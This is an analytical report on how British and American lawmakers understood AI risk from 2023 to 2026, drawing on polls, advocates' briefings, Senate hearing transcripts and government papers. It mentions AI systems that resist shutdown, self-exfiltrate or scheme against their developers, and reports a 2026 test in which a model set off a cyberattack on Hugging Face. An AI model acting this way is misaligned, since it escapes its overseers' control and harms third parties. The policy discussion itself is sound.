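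Although MPs lacked confidence in their own understanding of AI, Carter reports in *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do* that 44% were more optimistic than pessimistic about it, 27% were more pessimistic and 29% were unsure. Their views depended on how AI was used, with 57% comfortable with it filtering emails for spam and fraud but 67% uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content. Only 9% expected AI's effects to fall fairly across society.

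MPs did want caution. Information Age's *Just 6% of MPs confident in UK regulators to monitor AI* reports that 45% thought AI was developing too quickly, while 22% disagreed. Asked to choose a priority, 60% chose safety and 14% chose growth and innovation. The government's white paper in March had left AI to existing regulators, but only 6% of MPs believed those regulators had the skills for the job. Conservatives (7%) were hardly more confident than Labour MPs (6%).

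Appraise lists the subjects of the poll as jobs, fairness, the speed of development, regulators' competence and particular uses of AI. Catastrophe is not on the list, so an MP who put safety first may have been thinking of biased decisions or faked videos. Scientists and company heads published their statement on extinction on 30 May, the day before the poll closed, so nearly all the MPs must have answered before it appeared. The poll shows that most MPs were cautious about AI before extinction became a common topic in politics.

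Few senior congressional staff expected the interest in AI to produce a law in 2023. Punchbowl News, an outlet that covers Congress, polled them repeatedly that year with the firm LSG. In one edition, 13% thought Congress was likely to pass AI regulation that year (16% of Democratic staff and 11% of Republican staff). The same share expected a law on banking for the marijuana industry, while 82% expected Congress to reauthorise the Federal Aviation Administration. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill June 2023 Edition* (2023) reports a sample of 146 chiefs of staff, legislative directors, press secretaries and other senior aides, half from each party.

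These aides knew the legislative process well, and Congress did end the year without a comprehensive AI law. But their answers are evidence about Congress, not about their views on AI. An aide could have called a law unlikely whether they were terrified of AI or had never thought about it.

Congressional staff wanted better technical advice long before ChatGPT. In a 2016 survey of senior aides, cited by Kornberg and Kinsella (2023) in *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress*, 81% called access to good nonpartisan expertise "very important", but only 24% were "very satisfied" with what they had.

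Legislators may not need such knowledge themselves. Anna Lenhart, a former technology adviser to a Democratic congresswoman, said in Gulf News' *Why is US Congress racing to regulate AI* that members do not have to know the "nuts and bolts" of everything they regulate, and that their job is to understand a technology's effects on society, including its risks and benefits. Members can also ask Congress's own research agencies for technical assessments. Her argument is persuasive for data protection, where the harms are familiar, but less so for loss of control. Experts disagree about whether that danger is real, and a legislator who cannot follow their arguments has to decide which expert to trust.

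In July 2023 a person familiar with AI companies' dealings with Congress told the Los Angeles Times that there was a "dangerous dynamic" in which members rely on technical experts (*Congress wants to regulate AI. Big Tech is eager to help*, 2023). The source also described deference in Washington to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. A single anonymous source is weak evidence, but some of the people Nathan and Hyams interviewed in 2019 and 2020 had also complained that policymakers defer too much to those with technical knowledge.

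### Briefings for congressional staff

By early 2023 many people were offering to teach Congress about AI. Axios' *Who's schooling Congress on AI* (2023) quoted one briefing's invitation, which referred to "a clear lack of understanding of what AI is". Senator Mark Warner had met Altman and Tristan Harris, a prominent critic of the technology industry, and Representative Don Beyer was taking university courses towards a degree in machine learning. That summer, 28 aides attended a three-day workshop at Stanford University, according to the law firm Akin's *Congressional Staff Briefed on AI at Stanford* (2023). Attendance does not show what participants knew beforehand or what they learned.

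Akash Wasil gave a fuller account of what staff knew. In May and June 2023 he was working for the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that published the statement on extinction, which he had helped to draft. He asked to go to Washington because he wanted to know how officials saw catastrophic risk, and because almost nobody he consulted in AI governance had talked to congressional staff about it. He sent a mass email to aides who handled technology policy and held 50 to 70 meetings. He later described the meetings under the pen name Orpheus in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue with hath on the forum LessWrong.

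Most of the people he met were legislative assistants and correspondents, who rank below a member's chief of staff and legislative director. They typically told him that AI was important but that they had a hundred other priorities and had not had time to learn about it. They thanked him for answering basic questions, such as what a large language model is and how many companies build frontier models. They also asked about deepfakes and how to regulate AI without stifling innovation or losing to China.

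Wasil met very little ridicule when he raised extinction risk, though he had expected it. Many aides readily accepted that AI could threaten global security, and some said they were worried about "SkyNet-like AIs", a reference to the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. But they seldom intended to act, and a common response was relief that somebody else was working on the problem. In about 10% of offices, the member was interested enough to consider introducing a bill or helping to lead one. Wasil counted roughly four aides who cared a great deal about extinction risk and were well placed to advance legislation.

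Nathan and Hyams had anticipated this gap between belief and action. They compared catastrophic risk with climate change, where senior officials have long accepted the science but still do not act decisively. The aides Wasil spoke to were at an earlier stage, since they accepted the danger without knowing much about it. They could agree with him without giving anything up or committing their offices to act.

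Wasil's account is also weak evidence that staff had accepted the case for loss of control. He usually mentioned it as one item in a longer list of dangers, and later wished he had emphasised it more. The aides who brought up Skynet got the idea from a film, and it is unclear whether any of them could have explained how a trained system might come to resist its operators. Wasil pointed out that congressional staff are polite to visitors and would not have told him he was wasting their time, so he gave more weight to what they did afterwards. Some introduced him to colleagues or sent him drafts of their work, and a few introduced him to a total of two members of Congress.

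Jason Green-Lowe and Jakub Kraus of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, had similar access. They met more than 50 congressional aides while drafting a model bill, according to *Talking With People Who Speak to Congressional Staffers about AI risk*. Wasil had no draft bill, though many aides asked him for one, and he concluded that offices take visitors more seriously if they bring legislative text.

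About a year after the dialogue, Wasil added a note on what had changed. He thought advocates no longer needed to persuade officials in Washington that AI mattered for national security, because officials now largely accepted it. He urged advocates to explain the danger of misaligned systems instead. Washington's usual response to a dangerous new technology, he wrote, is to develop it before the country's adversaries do. Schmidt and Work had recommended that in 2021. This response makes sense if the danger is what an adversary would do with the technology, but it does not protect against a system that its makers cannot control.

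### Briefings for British parliamentarians

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants strict regulation of the most powerful AI systems, held similar meetings in Britain. Leticia García Martínez, one of its policy advisers, briefed more than 70 parliamentarians from several parties between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third were MPs (about 25 of the 650), a similar share sat in the House of Lords, and the rest belonged to the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

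In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85% of the lawmakers she met were only somewhat familiar with AI. Most of these had only used a chatbot occasionally, for simple tasks such as help with a speech. Their staff knew slightly more. One aide told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes", and she heard similar opinions fairly often. In early 2023, first-hand use had shown many officials how capable the models were, but two years later it was leading some of them to underrate AI.

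She blames a lack of time more than a lack of interest. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom spend most of their time on constituents' problems, and some peers have no dedicated staff. Hardly any office could spare someone to research AI. Several of the people she met said that technology companies often lobbied them about AI's benefits, and that they were glad to hear from a group concerned with its risks.

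Unlike any poll of officials, her account also records specific misunderstandings. One parliamentarian assured her that if a company were building a dangerously risky system, "the board will stop it". Others assumed that an AI system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers. It would only need to work out that another course of action served its goals better than the one its developers intended. Someone who believes that scheming requires malice will dismiss the risk for the wrong reason once an engineer explains that the software has no feelings.

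When García Martínez asked the parliamentarians to publicly support ControlAI's campaign, one in three agreed. The campaign statement acknowledged concern that AI poses an extinction risk and called for targeted regulation of the most advanced systems. People had warned ControlAI that no legislator would sign anything so strongly worded. A public signature is better evidence than the friendly reception Wasil described, because a politician may have to defend the signature to colleagues, voters and journalists.

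Her method suggests that many of them signed because they trusted the people who had issued the warning. She found that saying "AI poses an extinction risk" on her own authority did not work well, so she opened with the 2023 statement and gave the parliamentarian the list of signatories to read. Some objected that company heads were exaggerating AI's power in order to attract investors. She replied that independent scientists had given the same warning, as had employees willing to forfeit valuable shares to speak out. Relying on trusted people is a sensible way for a busy non-specialist to weigh a technical claim, but it can lead them to acknowledge a risk without understanding how the harm would come about.

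Wasil and García Martínez were advocates, and they met only people who had agreed to see them. People who accept a meeting about AI risk are probably more interested in it than their colleagues, so one in three is likely too high an estimate of the support ControlAI would have found across Parliament. For the same reason, the rest of Parliament probably knew even less about AI than the people García Martínez met.

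Advocates have a motive to describe officials as ignorant but open to persuasion, because it helps them argue for more briefings. The polls support the claim of ignorance. Only 23% of the MPs YouGov questioned felt that they understood AI's implications, and only 30% of local American officials felt adequately informed. But the polls did not measure how open officials were to the case for extinction risk. Most of García Martínez's meetings took place in 2025, so the support she gathered is not evidence of what parliamentarians believed by the end of 2024, though the low level of knowledge she found probably existed then too.

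### Later evidence

Support for ControlAI's campaign has grown since then. Ahmed (2026) reported in July, in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that more than 125 British lawmakers backed it. The campaign now asks the government to recognise superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as a threat to national and global security. People with different worries can support that request. Luciana Berger, the member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign, told Ahmed that superintelligence posed an existential risk. She also complained that Britain depends entirely on American and Chinese models and called for investment in its own.

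Newer polls of congressional aides have focused on who should regulate AI. In a CNCT Capitol Pulse survey reported by the Institute for Family Studies in *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026), 57% wanted a combination of federal and state regulation. CNCT Capitol Pulse also found that 86% of aides looked to government first to regulate AI, according to HillFaith's *Congressional Aides Nearly Unanimous Feds Should Regulate AI*. The figure was 96% among Democratic aides and 77% among Republican aides, and the remaining Republicans chose private industry. In 2023, barely one in eight senior aides expected Congress to pass any AI regulation that year.

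## What US legislators said and heard: hearings, forums and public statements

Members of Congress also questioned company heads and scientists in public. Unlike polls and private briefings, the transcripts record what politicians asked immediately after hearing a warning. The questions are an imperfect guide to what members believed, because staff often draft them. Senators with seven minutes and an audience may also ask about elections for reasons unrelated to how likely they think a catastrophe is.

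The fullest record comes from six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican.

### May 2023: Altman, Marcus and Montgomery

The first hearing took place on 16 May 2023, two weeks before the one-sentence statement on extinction. The Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), lists 13 senators as present. They heard from Sam Altman of OpenAI, IBM's chief privacy officer Christina Montgomery, and Gary Marcus, a retired New York University psychologist known for criticising the limits of AI systems.

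Blumenthal opened with a recording of software imitating his voice, reading a speech that ChatGPT had written. He listed harms that had already happened, including disinformation, housing discrimination and fraud by impersonation, and said perhaps his biggest nightmare was the loss of millions of jobs. Hawley wondered whether AI would turn out more like the printing press or the atom bomb, and said nobody in the room knew.

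The witnesses disagreed about what to regulate. Altman suggested that the government license and test models above a certain level of capability. Montgomery wanted rules for particular uses of AI, not for the technology itself. Marcus asked for a safety review before any wide release, like the one new drugs go through, and told the senators that even the makers of these systems did not entirely understand how the systems worked. None of the three explained in their opening statements how AI might cause human extinction.

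The subject came up anyway, when Blumenthal read out an old remark by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal then said, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs", and asked Altman what his biggest nightmare was. Altman could not have meant jobs, since unemployment does not threaten humanity's existence.

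Altman did not correct him. He talked about jobs and advised the senators to think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature". Montgomery also talked about jobs. Marcus then said that employment was probably not Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never said what his worst fear was. Given a second chance to answer, Altman said he feared that his industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways, and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". Blumenthal thanked him, and Hawley began asking about voters and opinion polls.

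Blumenthal read the relevant sentence aloud but had clearly not followed the argument. Altman, the witness best placed to explain it, chose a vaguer answer. A senator relying on that exchange would have learned that Altman was worried, but not that he had once written about the literal end of humanity.

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI, that this might not stop them from regulating it in harmful ways, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use it, deliberately or not, "to kill all of us". He asked them for two or three rules in plain English.

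Altman proposed a licensing agency, independent audits and tests for dangerous capabilities. One test would check whether a model could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning copy itself onto computers its developers do not control. Kennedy had described people using AI to kill, whereas this test addressed developers losing control of a model, but neither man remarked on the difference. Kennedy asked Altman to send the details, then asked whether he would be qualified to administer the rules and whether he made a lot of money. He did not ask why a model might copy itself or whether any model had come close to doing so.

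Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, followed the case for licensing more closely. She observed that making companies label fake images doesn't require a licensing scheme. Altman agreed, and said he wanted licences for the much more powerful systems that would come as companies approached AGI. Hirono accepted this, then challenged Montgomery's plan to regulate only uses. She said the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, and she found it hard to see how a rule about uses would distinguish the two. This is one of the main arguments for regulating general-purpose models directly, and she made it in her own words. But she spoke only of "major harms" from AGI and did not ask what they would be.

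Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, supported equally strict regulation, but his reasons came from consumer protection. He talked about suing the maker of a faulty ladder, and about a mother who could not sue a social media company after bullying drove her child to suicide. He compared AI to nuclear power plants, which nobody may build without a licence. Altman and Marcus agreed with him that a new agency should oversee the companies, and Altman also agreed that it should be able to grant and revoke licences. When Montgomery said that existing regulators could do the job, Graham told her he did not understand how she could think so. A politician could therefore support licensing, the strictest measure under discussion, without any view on whether AI might escape human control.

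Of the first ten senators to ask questions, only Blumenthal and Kennedy mentioned a threat to everyone's life. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked who would pay musicians when software imitated Garth Brooks. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota described a tweet by ChatGPT that directed voters to a made-up address, and Alex Padilla of California was concerned about languages other than English. Several senators said that Congress had acted too late on social media and must not repeat the mistake. Senator Josh Hawley's office put election integrity and company liability in the headline of its press release that day, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023).

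A few questions showed technical preparation. Chris Coons of Delaware asked whether developers should give a model written principles to follow, a method called constitutional AI, instead of training it on labelled examples of harmful content. Hawley brought a month-old research paper on using language models to predict survey answers. Senators and their staff could evidently learn the technical details of subjects they thought mattered, and in May 2023 most of them thought manipulation, jobs and copyright mattered.

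### July 2023: Amodei, Bengio and Russell

Ten weeks later, on 25 July, the subcommittee heard from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and from Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The transcript, which has the same main title as the first, *Oversight of A.I.* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024), lists only five senators as present. Many members were flying back to Washington that day.

Blumenthal's opening statement had changed a great deal. He still listed job losses, but no longer at the top. He spoke of "potentially even human extinction", a system that might resist being switched off, and an AI starting a nuclear response to an attack that had not happened. He wanted a new agency to both write rules and fund research on countermeasures against "autonomous, out-of-control scenarios".

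He said he had changed his view because people in Connecticut and elsewhere kept telling him that AI was "scary", and because he had read the witnesses' written testimony, which reinforced their fears. The statement on extinction had also come out since the first hearing, and he noted that many experts besides these three had raised an existential threat. He was therefore largely reporting what experts believed, which is a reasonable basis for a politician's view but does not show that he could have defended it himself.

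The witnesses gave him more useful information than Altman had. Amodei divided the risks into short-term ones such as bias, medium-term ones from misuse, and long-term ones from models that act on their own. He concentrated on biological weapons. He said that some steps in making them can't be found on Google or in textbooks, and that the need for specialist knowledge protects the public. Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to check whether AI could supply those steps, and found that existing tools could supply some of them, "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from the pace of improvement, he saw a substantial risk that models would supply all of them within two to three years.

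Amodei's forecast was testable and concerned a specific danger, but his opening statement gave no figures from the study, and the last step of his argument was an extrapolation. The interim scientific report of May 2024 found no strong evidence of this danger in the models of the day. During 2025, within the period his forecast covered, several companies added safeguards because they could no longer rule the danger out. Their uncertainty doesn't establish that models had the capability he predicted, but he was roughly right about when the concern would arise.

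Bengio told the senators that he and other leading researchers had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it might be only years or decades away. He suggested that governments judge a system by who has access to it, whether it acts as its makers intend, how capable it is, and how much it can affect the world, directly or through people. He said that by his calculations, good regulation might cut the probability of a "rogue AI" by a factor of about 100, but he did not explain the calculation and nobody asked him to.

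Russell asked, "How do we maintain power forever over entities more powerful than ourselves?" He described the "King Midas problem", in which a machine pursues exactly the objective people gave it and the objective turns out to be wrong. Social media companies, he said, had trained algorithms to maximise clicks, and the algorithms did so by manipulating users. He said the problem is worse with language models because developers do not choose the objective. The models learn to imitate human writing and probably absorb human goals along the way.

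Russell's main remedy was compulsory recall. If a system broke certain rules, for instance by copying itself or helping terrorists make a biological weapon, the company would have to withdraw it until the company could show that this would never happen again. He thought the threat of going out of business would push companies to understand their systems or redesign them into ones they could understand. He also wanted a kill switch for any system that replicated itself or broke into other computers.

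Blumenthal's first question was about the 2024 election. In the second round he returned to what he called "superhuman AI", by which he meant a system that might create a pandemic virus or poison Washington's water supply "on its own". He distinguished between harm by malicious people, mistakes by an AI, and "malign operation of AI itself". This was real progress since May, when he had taken a warning about the survival of humanity to be about employment.

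He also made errors. He said the witnesses all agreed that superhuman AI was perhaps only a couple of years away, and Bengio reminded him that it might take a couple of decades. He described an AI as "in effect, programmed" to resist being turned off, but the worry is that a system could come to resist without anyone programming it to.

Blumenthal's later questions were better. He knew that Anthropic and OpenAI had tested their models for self-replication, and asked whether the law should require "safety brakes" for shutting a system down. Amodei said yes, because tests would sometimes pass a model that later proved dangerous. Blumenthal asked whether companies should have to report serious incidents, and all three witnesses nodded. He noted that Anthropic had used biosecurity experts for tests that another company had reportedly given to graduate students, and asked whether the law should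 set qualifications for testers. That question showed he understood that a reassuring result is only as reliable as the test that produced it. The exchange came closer to technical understanding than any other in the two hearings.

Hawley heard the same testimony, but for him "the true nightmare" was a world in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI. Minutes after the warning about biological weapons, he asked Amodei how much of Anthropic Google owned (at least 10%, according to press reports he cited). When he turned to national security, he asked where the chips came from and what a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would do to AI production. Amodei replied that the dangerous applications might arrive in two or three years, but moving chip factories to the United States would probably take five to seven. Hawley agreed that moving them was essential, then turned to the wages of Kenyan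 workers who had screened violent text for OpenAI.

Hawley asked serious questions about who controls AI, and fear of concentrated power is a long-standing reason to regulate it. Russell, however, testified about whether anyone would control it at all. Klobuchar and Blackburn focused mostly on elections, telephone scams, privacy and music.

Advocates for AI safety were pleased with the hearing. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023) commended members and witnesses for a "substantive discussion of existential risks". *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk*, posted on a forum for effective altruists, was expected to contain a handful of quotations, but there turned out to be "a surprising amount" on the subject. Both were written by people looking for such passages. Almost all of the senators' remarks on existential risk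 came from Richard Blumenthal. Even his office's press release, *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, opened with his warning about uncontrolled AI and then moved immediately to election security.

### Six hearings taken together

Although their fears about AI differed, Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a bill together later that summer. It would have had a federal agency register, audit and license the developers of advanced models, as Roll Call's *Downplaying AI’s existential risks is a fatal error, some say* reported the following year.

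The subcommittee's third hearing was on legislation, with witnesses from Microsoft, the chip company Nvidia and Boston University. The fourth was on journalism and the fifth on election deepfakes. The sixth, in September 2024, was the only one that focused on people who had worked inside AI companies. Witnesses included William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff; Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former OpenAI board member; Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher who had criticised the AI Impacts survey; and David Evan Harris of the University of California, Berkeley. The senators wanted to hear about the companies from people other than their chief executives.

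Rachel Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) is the only systematic study of the whole series. Leach reviewed about 15 hours of recorded testimony. She sorted the witnesses by affiliation, then marked passages of one to six lines and grouped them into themes, while writing memos about how the speakers understood AI. She looked for ideas that began with industry and that senators repeated, and found three.

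One claim is that AI will bring enormous benefits. Altman said that OpenAI hoped to build tools that would one day help cure cancer, but admitted that its current systems could not. Leach argues that senators tended to leave out this limitation. She quotes Blumenthal listing cancer cures and help with climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses".

Senators and a witness also suggested that nobody can stop AI. Nvidia's chief scientist told the subcommittee that the genie was already out of the bottle, an image Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey had used in the first hearing. In July, Blumenthal said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush. Two of the three witnesses at that hearing had signed the letter asking for a pause, but neither challenged his remark.

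The last is national rivalry, the belief that American companies are building AI that serves American values and must stay ahead of China's. Coons worried that Chinese systems would reinforce the Communist Party's values and asked how the United States could promote AI that strengthened open markets and democracy.

Leach's quotations show that both legislators and witnesses expressed these ideas. Of these, the belief that AI is unstoppable matters most for severe risk, because a senator who holds it may fully accept that AI could escape control and still consider only measures that let development continue, such as licences, audits and recalls. This was roughly Blumenthal's position in July.

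The evidence for her larger claims is weaker. She worked alone, so no second reader checked her coding, and she did not count how often each idea appeared or compare it with how often speakers voiced fear. She is also an open critic of the industry who thinks language models merely copy their training material. She says the witnesses "overwhelmingly" represented technology companies, but her totals are inconsistent. She counts ten industry representatives among 16 participants (63%) in the text, but elsewhere she counts 21 witnesses, all listed in the appendix, which would make ten just under half. She labels only eight of the 21 solely as industry.

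In the transcripts, Altman and Blumenthal both supported a licence that an agency could refuse, and Altman agreed with Graham that the agency should be able to put a company out of business. This contradicts Leach's further conclusion that neither Altman nor Blumenthal was willing to consider regulation that would slow development or limit the companies' power. Altman endorsed such an agency under oath, though he might not have welcomed it in practice.

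### The Insight Forums and the Senate roadmap

While the subcommittee met in public, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer organised closed-door briefings for senators. In these AI Insight Forums, which ran through the autumn of 2023, senators discussed AI with company executives, civil society groups and researchers. Critics objected to the secrecy, which also limits what outsiders can learn about senators' understanding. Participants' written statements record what senators were told, but not which warnings senators questioned or ignored.

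On 6 December 2023 a Senate forum took up "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". A year earlier, a Senate leader would have been unlikely to put "alignment" and "doomsday" on an invitation. Hodan Omaar (2023), a policy analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, submitted a sceptical statement, but she fairly described three ways in which very advanced AI might cause an existential disaster. Developers might build a system whose goals differed from their own, terrorists might use AI to design a pathogen, or AI might upset the balance between nuclear powers, for example by revealing to one where another keeps its retaliatory weapons.

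Omaar then argued that talk of "God-like AI", a phrase from the investor Ian Hogarth, was a way of frightening people. She compared it with the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists published papers on the possibility and newspapers spread the idea, but it did not happen.

The comparison shows that experts can discuss unlikely catastrophes, but it is less useful as evidence about AI. Physicists could point out that cosmic rays had struck the Earth with more energy than the collider's beams for billions of years without harm, while AI researchers have no similar natural experiment to cite.

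Omaar told the senators that some experts were worried about the risk and others were not, and that since policymakers could not know which group was right, they would have to deal with the possibility that the risk was real. She doubted that an international panel like the one on climate change would help, because there was too little research on AI safety for the panel's consensus to mean much. She proposed an institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. It would agree on a definition of AGI, design tests for it, watch for its arrival, and plan in advance whom to alert.

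Such an institute would have given the government a capacity it lacked, but it would have warned officials only after somebody had built AGI, when there might be little time left to act. It would also have missed dangers that do not depend on AGI, such as AI help with biological weapons, which Amodei had described to senators five months earlier.

Others at the forums went further than Omaar. At one, Montgomery said that she did not think AI was an existential risk to humanity and that the country did not need a licensing regime, according to a colleague quoted by Roll Call. IBM preferred to let people sue over harms after they occurred. It also favoured open models that outsiders can inspect, on the theory that many developers will find more dangers than one company. Lawsuits can compensate the victims of a biased hiring tool but would be of little use after a catastrophe, and a developer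 cannot recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

In May 2024 Schumer and his bipartisan working group published a roadmap for legislation, in which they mostly asked the Senate's existing committees to take up the issues in the usual way. By Roll Call's count, the roadmap and its accompanying material mentioned existential risk once, in describing a forum where some participants had feared severe harm from AI and others had been more hopeful. This was an accurate summary of expert opinion, but it left out how many experts were concerned, what they feared, and what evidence might settle the matter.

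Those who took the danger seriously were disappointed, including Senator Mitt Romney of Utah, who complained that the United States had taken no regulatory action against "existential, or health, or other serious consequences". In April he and a fellow Republican, Jerry Moran of Kansas, had joined Jack Reed of Rhode Island and Angus King of Maine, who both sat with the Democrats, in proposing federal oversight of "only the very largest and most advanced models". Their proposal covered biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, which are all forms of misuse, so even the senators most willing to legislate on frontier AI had not explicitly included loss of control.

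In the House, Ted Lieu and Sara Jacobs had secured a narrower measure, a clause in the draft defence bill that required a human to take part in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Lieu, a California Democrat with a computer science degree, had signed the statement on extinction. He told Roll Call in mid-2024 that "we're still gathering data" on how to stop AI from explaining how to make a chemical or biological weapon. He was one of the best-informed members of Congress, so few others can have been further along. Romney did not expect his own proposal to pass that year, because Congress moved "as slow as molasses".

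### How many members of Congress took AGI seriously

The hearings cover only a few senators, mostly ones who had chosen to work on technology. A later exercise tried to cover every sitting member of Congress. One language model, Anthropic's Claude, searched the web for each member's public statements on AI, and another, OpenAI's GPT-4o, scored them. The scores measured how seriously members took AGI, how much they worried about a threat to humanity, and how far they saw AI as a contest with China. The exercise covered members who served after the 2024 election, so the results describe a period when AI was more prominent than it had been in 2023.

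Claude found nothing substantial on AI for 151 members. Only about 20 of the 535 members of the two chambers, or 4%, appeared to take AGI seriously, and they came from both parties. Several of them wanted to reach AGI first and had not said that it might be dangerous. Concern about human extinction also appeared in both parties, though most of the members who scored highest on it were Democrats. Members of both parties talked about China, and the most conservative members were the most likely to talk only about China.

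Three of the members most concerned about safety had technical training: Lieu; Bill Foster, a physicist who had programmed neural networks in the 1990s; and Don Beyer, who was by then enrolled in a master's programme in machine learning. AI experts who knew the safety arguments also worried more, and in both groups it is unclear whether the knowledge caused the worry or the reverse.

The author describes the scores as noisy and the method as subjective, and found at least one small error in the quotations. A search for public statements also misses what members believe but do not say, and it mixes old remarks with new ones. Blumenthal, for example, is among the 20 because of a quotation from his opening speech of July 2023. Still, no plausible amount of noise would turn 20 members into a majority. The general pattern of a few engaged members and many who had said little matches what Akash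 Wasil found in congressional offices in 2023.

### State legislatures

State governments were also studying AI, and 31 had set up committees to do so by the time of a 2026 analysis. For that analysis, *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues read the 18 reports the committees had published, all but one since 2023. They recorded every risk each report mentioned, however briefly, and compared the results with a database of risks from 65 research documents.

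| Risk | Research documents that mention it | State reports that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| AI having dangerous capabilities | 25% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 37% | 44% |
| AI working less well for some groups of people | 17% | 50% |

No state report mentioned the possibility of an AI system acting on its own goals. The paper gives the share of reports that mentioned cyberattacks and weapons as 16% in one place and 13% in another. Three of the 18 reports would be 16.7%, and no whole number of reports comes to 13%, so 16% is probably correct.

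The gap is real but overstates how much the states had missed. The database draws on documents that classify AI risks, which naturally list more risks than a report on how a state might use chatbots to serve its residents. Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge this difference. State committees also had good reason to focus on matters within their power, such as schools, hiring and government services. But a report only had to mention loss of control in passing to be counted as covering it, and none did, even though almost all appeared after the public warnings of 2023.

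The advice the committees received may partly explain this. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outsiders who informed the committee came from industry and three came from civic groups. Across their reports, the committees gave more space to AI's benefits than to its risks in most fields they discussed, and they mentioned no risks in agriculture.

California's legislature was the main exception. In 2024 it passed SB 1047, a frontier model safety bill that would have required developers to build in a "kill switch", much as Russell had recommended to the Senate a year earlier. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2026 he signed two milder bills, one on independent assessments of frontier models and the other on a register of AI auditors. Neither requires a kill switch, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026).

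### Congress in late 2026

By September 2026 loss of control had become an ordinary subject in Congress, largely because of recent events. In July an OpenAI test had set off a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hawley, who in 2023 had asked about Google's shareholding and Kenyan wages, wrote to Altman about "AI models going rogue" and called OpenAI's conduct reckless. He planned a subcommittee investigation and asked for answers to 16 questions by 1 October.

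Klobuchar's priorities had shifted in the same way. She was negotiating an AI safety bill with two Republicans, Ted Cruz of Texas and Senate Majority Leader John Thune. People close to the talks said the main prompt was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned that the race to build self-improving models might end in human extinction. They considered the bill the only realistic chance to pass AI safety legislation before the November elections. OpenAI was also pressing Congress to act, as Altman had in 2023.

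In the House, Foster and Lieu were leading a push for Democrats to create a select committee on AI, with the power to compel testimony, if they won control of the chamber. Lieu also wanted any federal law to include the kill switch requirement that California had failed to enact. LaCasse notes that Democrats on committees that already oversaw AI might resist giving up jurisdiction.

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont went furthest, preparing a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause AI development more broadly. He also invited colleagues from both parties to a closed briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers", with Geoffrey Hinton among the speakers. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill that month, the magazine Reason reported in November, but it had not become law.

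## What British government papers said, from the March 2023 white paper to the 2024 election

Unlike a statement by a member of Congress, a British government paper usually needs the agreement of several departments before ministers publish it, so its wording shows an agreed position rather than any minister's private view. Between March 2023 and July 2024, the government's discussion of severe risk moved from a box deep inside a policy paper to the Prime Minister's own speeches. Ministers first called rules for the most capable models premature, but later accepted that such rules would eventually come.

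### The white paper of March 2023

The UK government presented its white paper on AI regulation to Parliament on 29 March 2023, a week after the letter calling for a pause. Ministers wanted existing regulators to apply five principles, including safety and fairness, to AI within their own sectors. They planned no new regulator and, at first, no new law. They also preferred to regulate uses of AI, reasoning that a chatbot summarising an article poses different risks from the same chatbot giving medical advice.

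Their examples of harm suited this plan. They included a biased tool for assessing loan applicants, a deepfake pornographic video, household devices that record conversations, and phishing attacks by hackers with little technical skill. All of these were possible with the technology of the day.

The March 2023 white paper mentioned existential risk in a box about risk assessment. Officials proposed a central team to monitor risks that no single regulator covered, including existential risks from AGI and AI's potential contribution to biological threats. They called these risks "high impact but low probability", but did not explain in the box how they had judged the probability. They also said that a pro-innovation approach meant tolerating some risk. The government had acknowledged existential risk to Parliament two months before the subject reached the headlines.

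Officials also identified the main weakness of their own plan. They wrote that large language models were unlikely to fall within any one regulator's remit, although a defect in one model could quickly affect every product built on it. Large language models are a type of foundation model, a general-purpose model that companies can adapt for many products. Officials noted that researchers had not agreed on how foundation models worked, what risks they posed or even what they could do. Ministers concluded that it was too early to act, but this lack of knowledge was also a reason to make developers test their models and report the results, since the government might otherwise not learn more. The closest ministers came to this was to suggest that developers might have to report models over a certain size.

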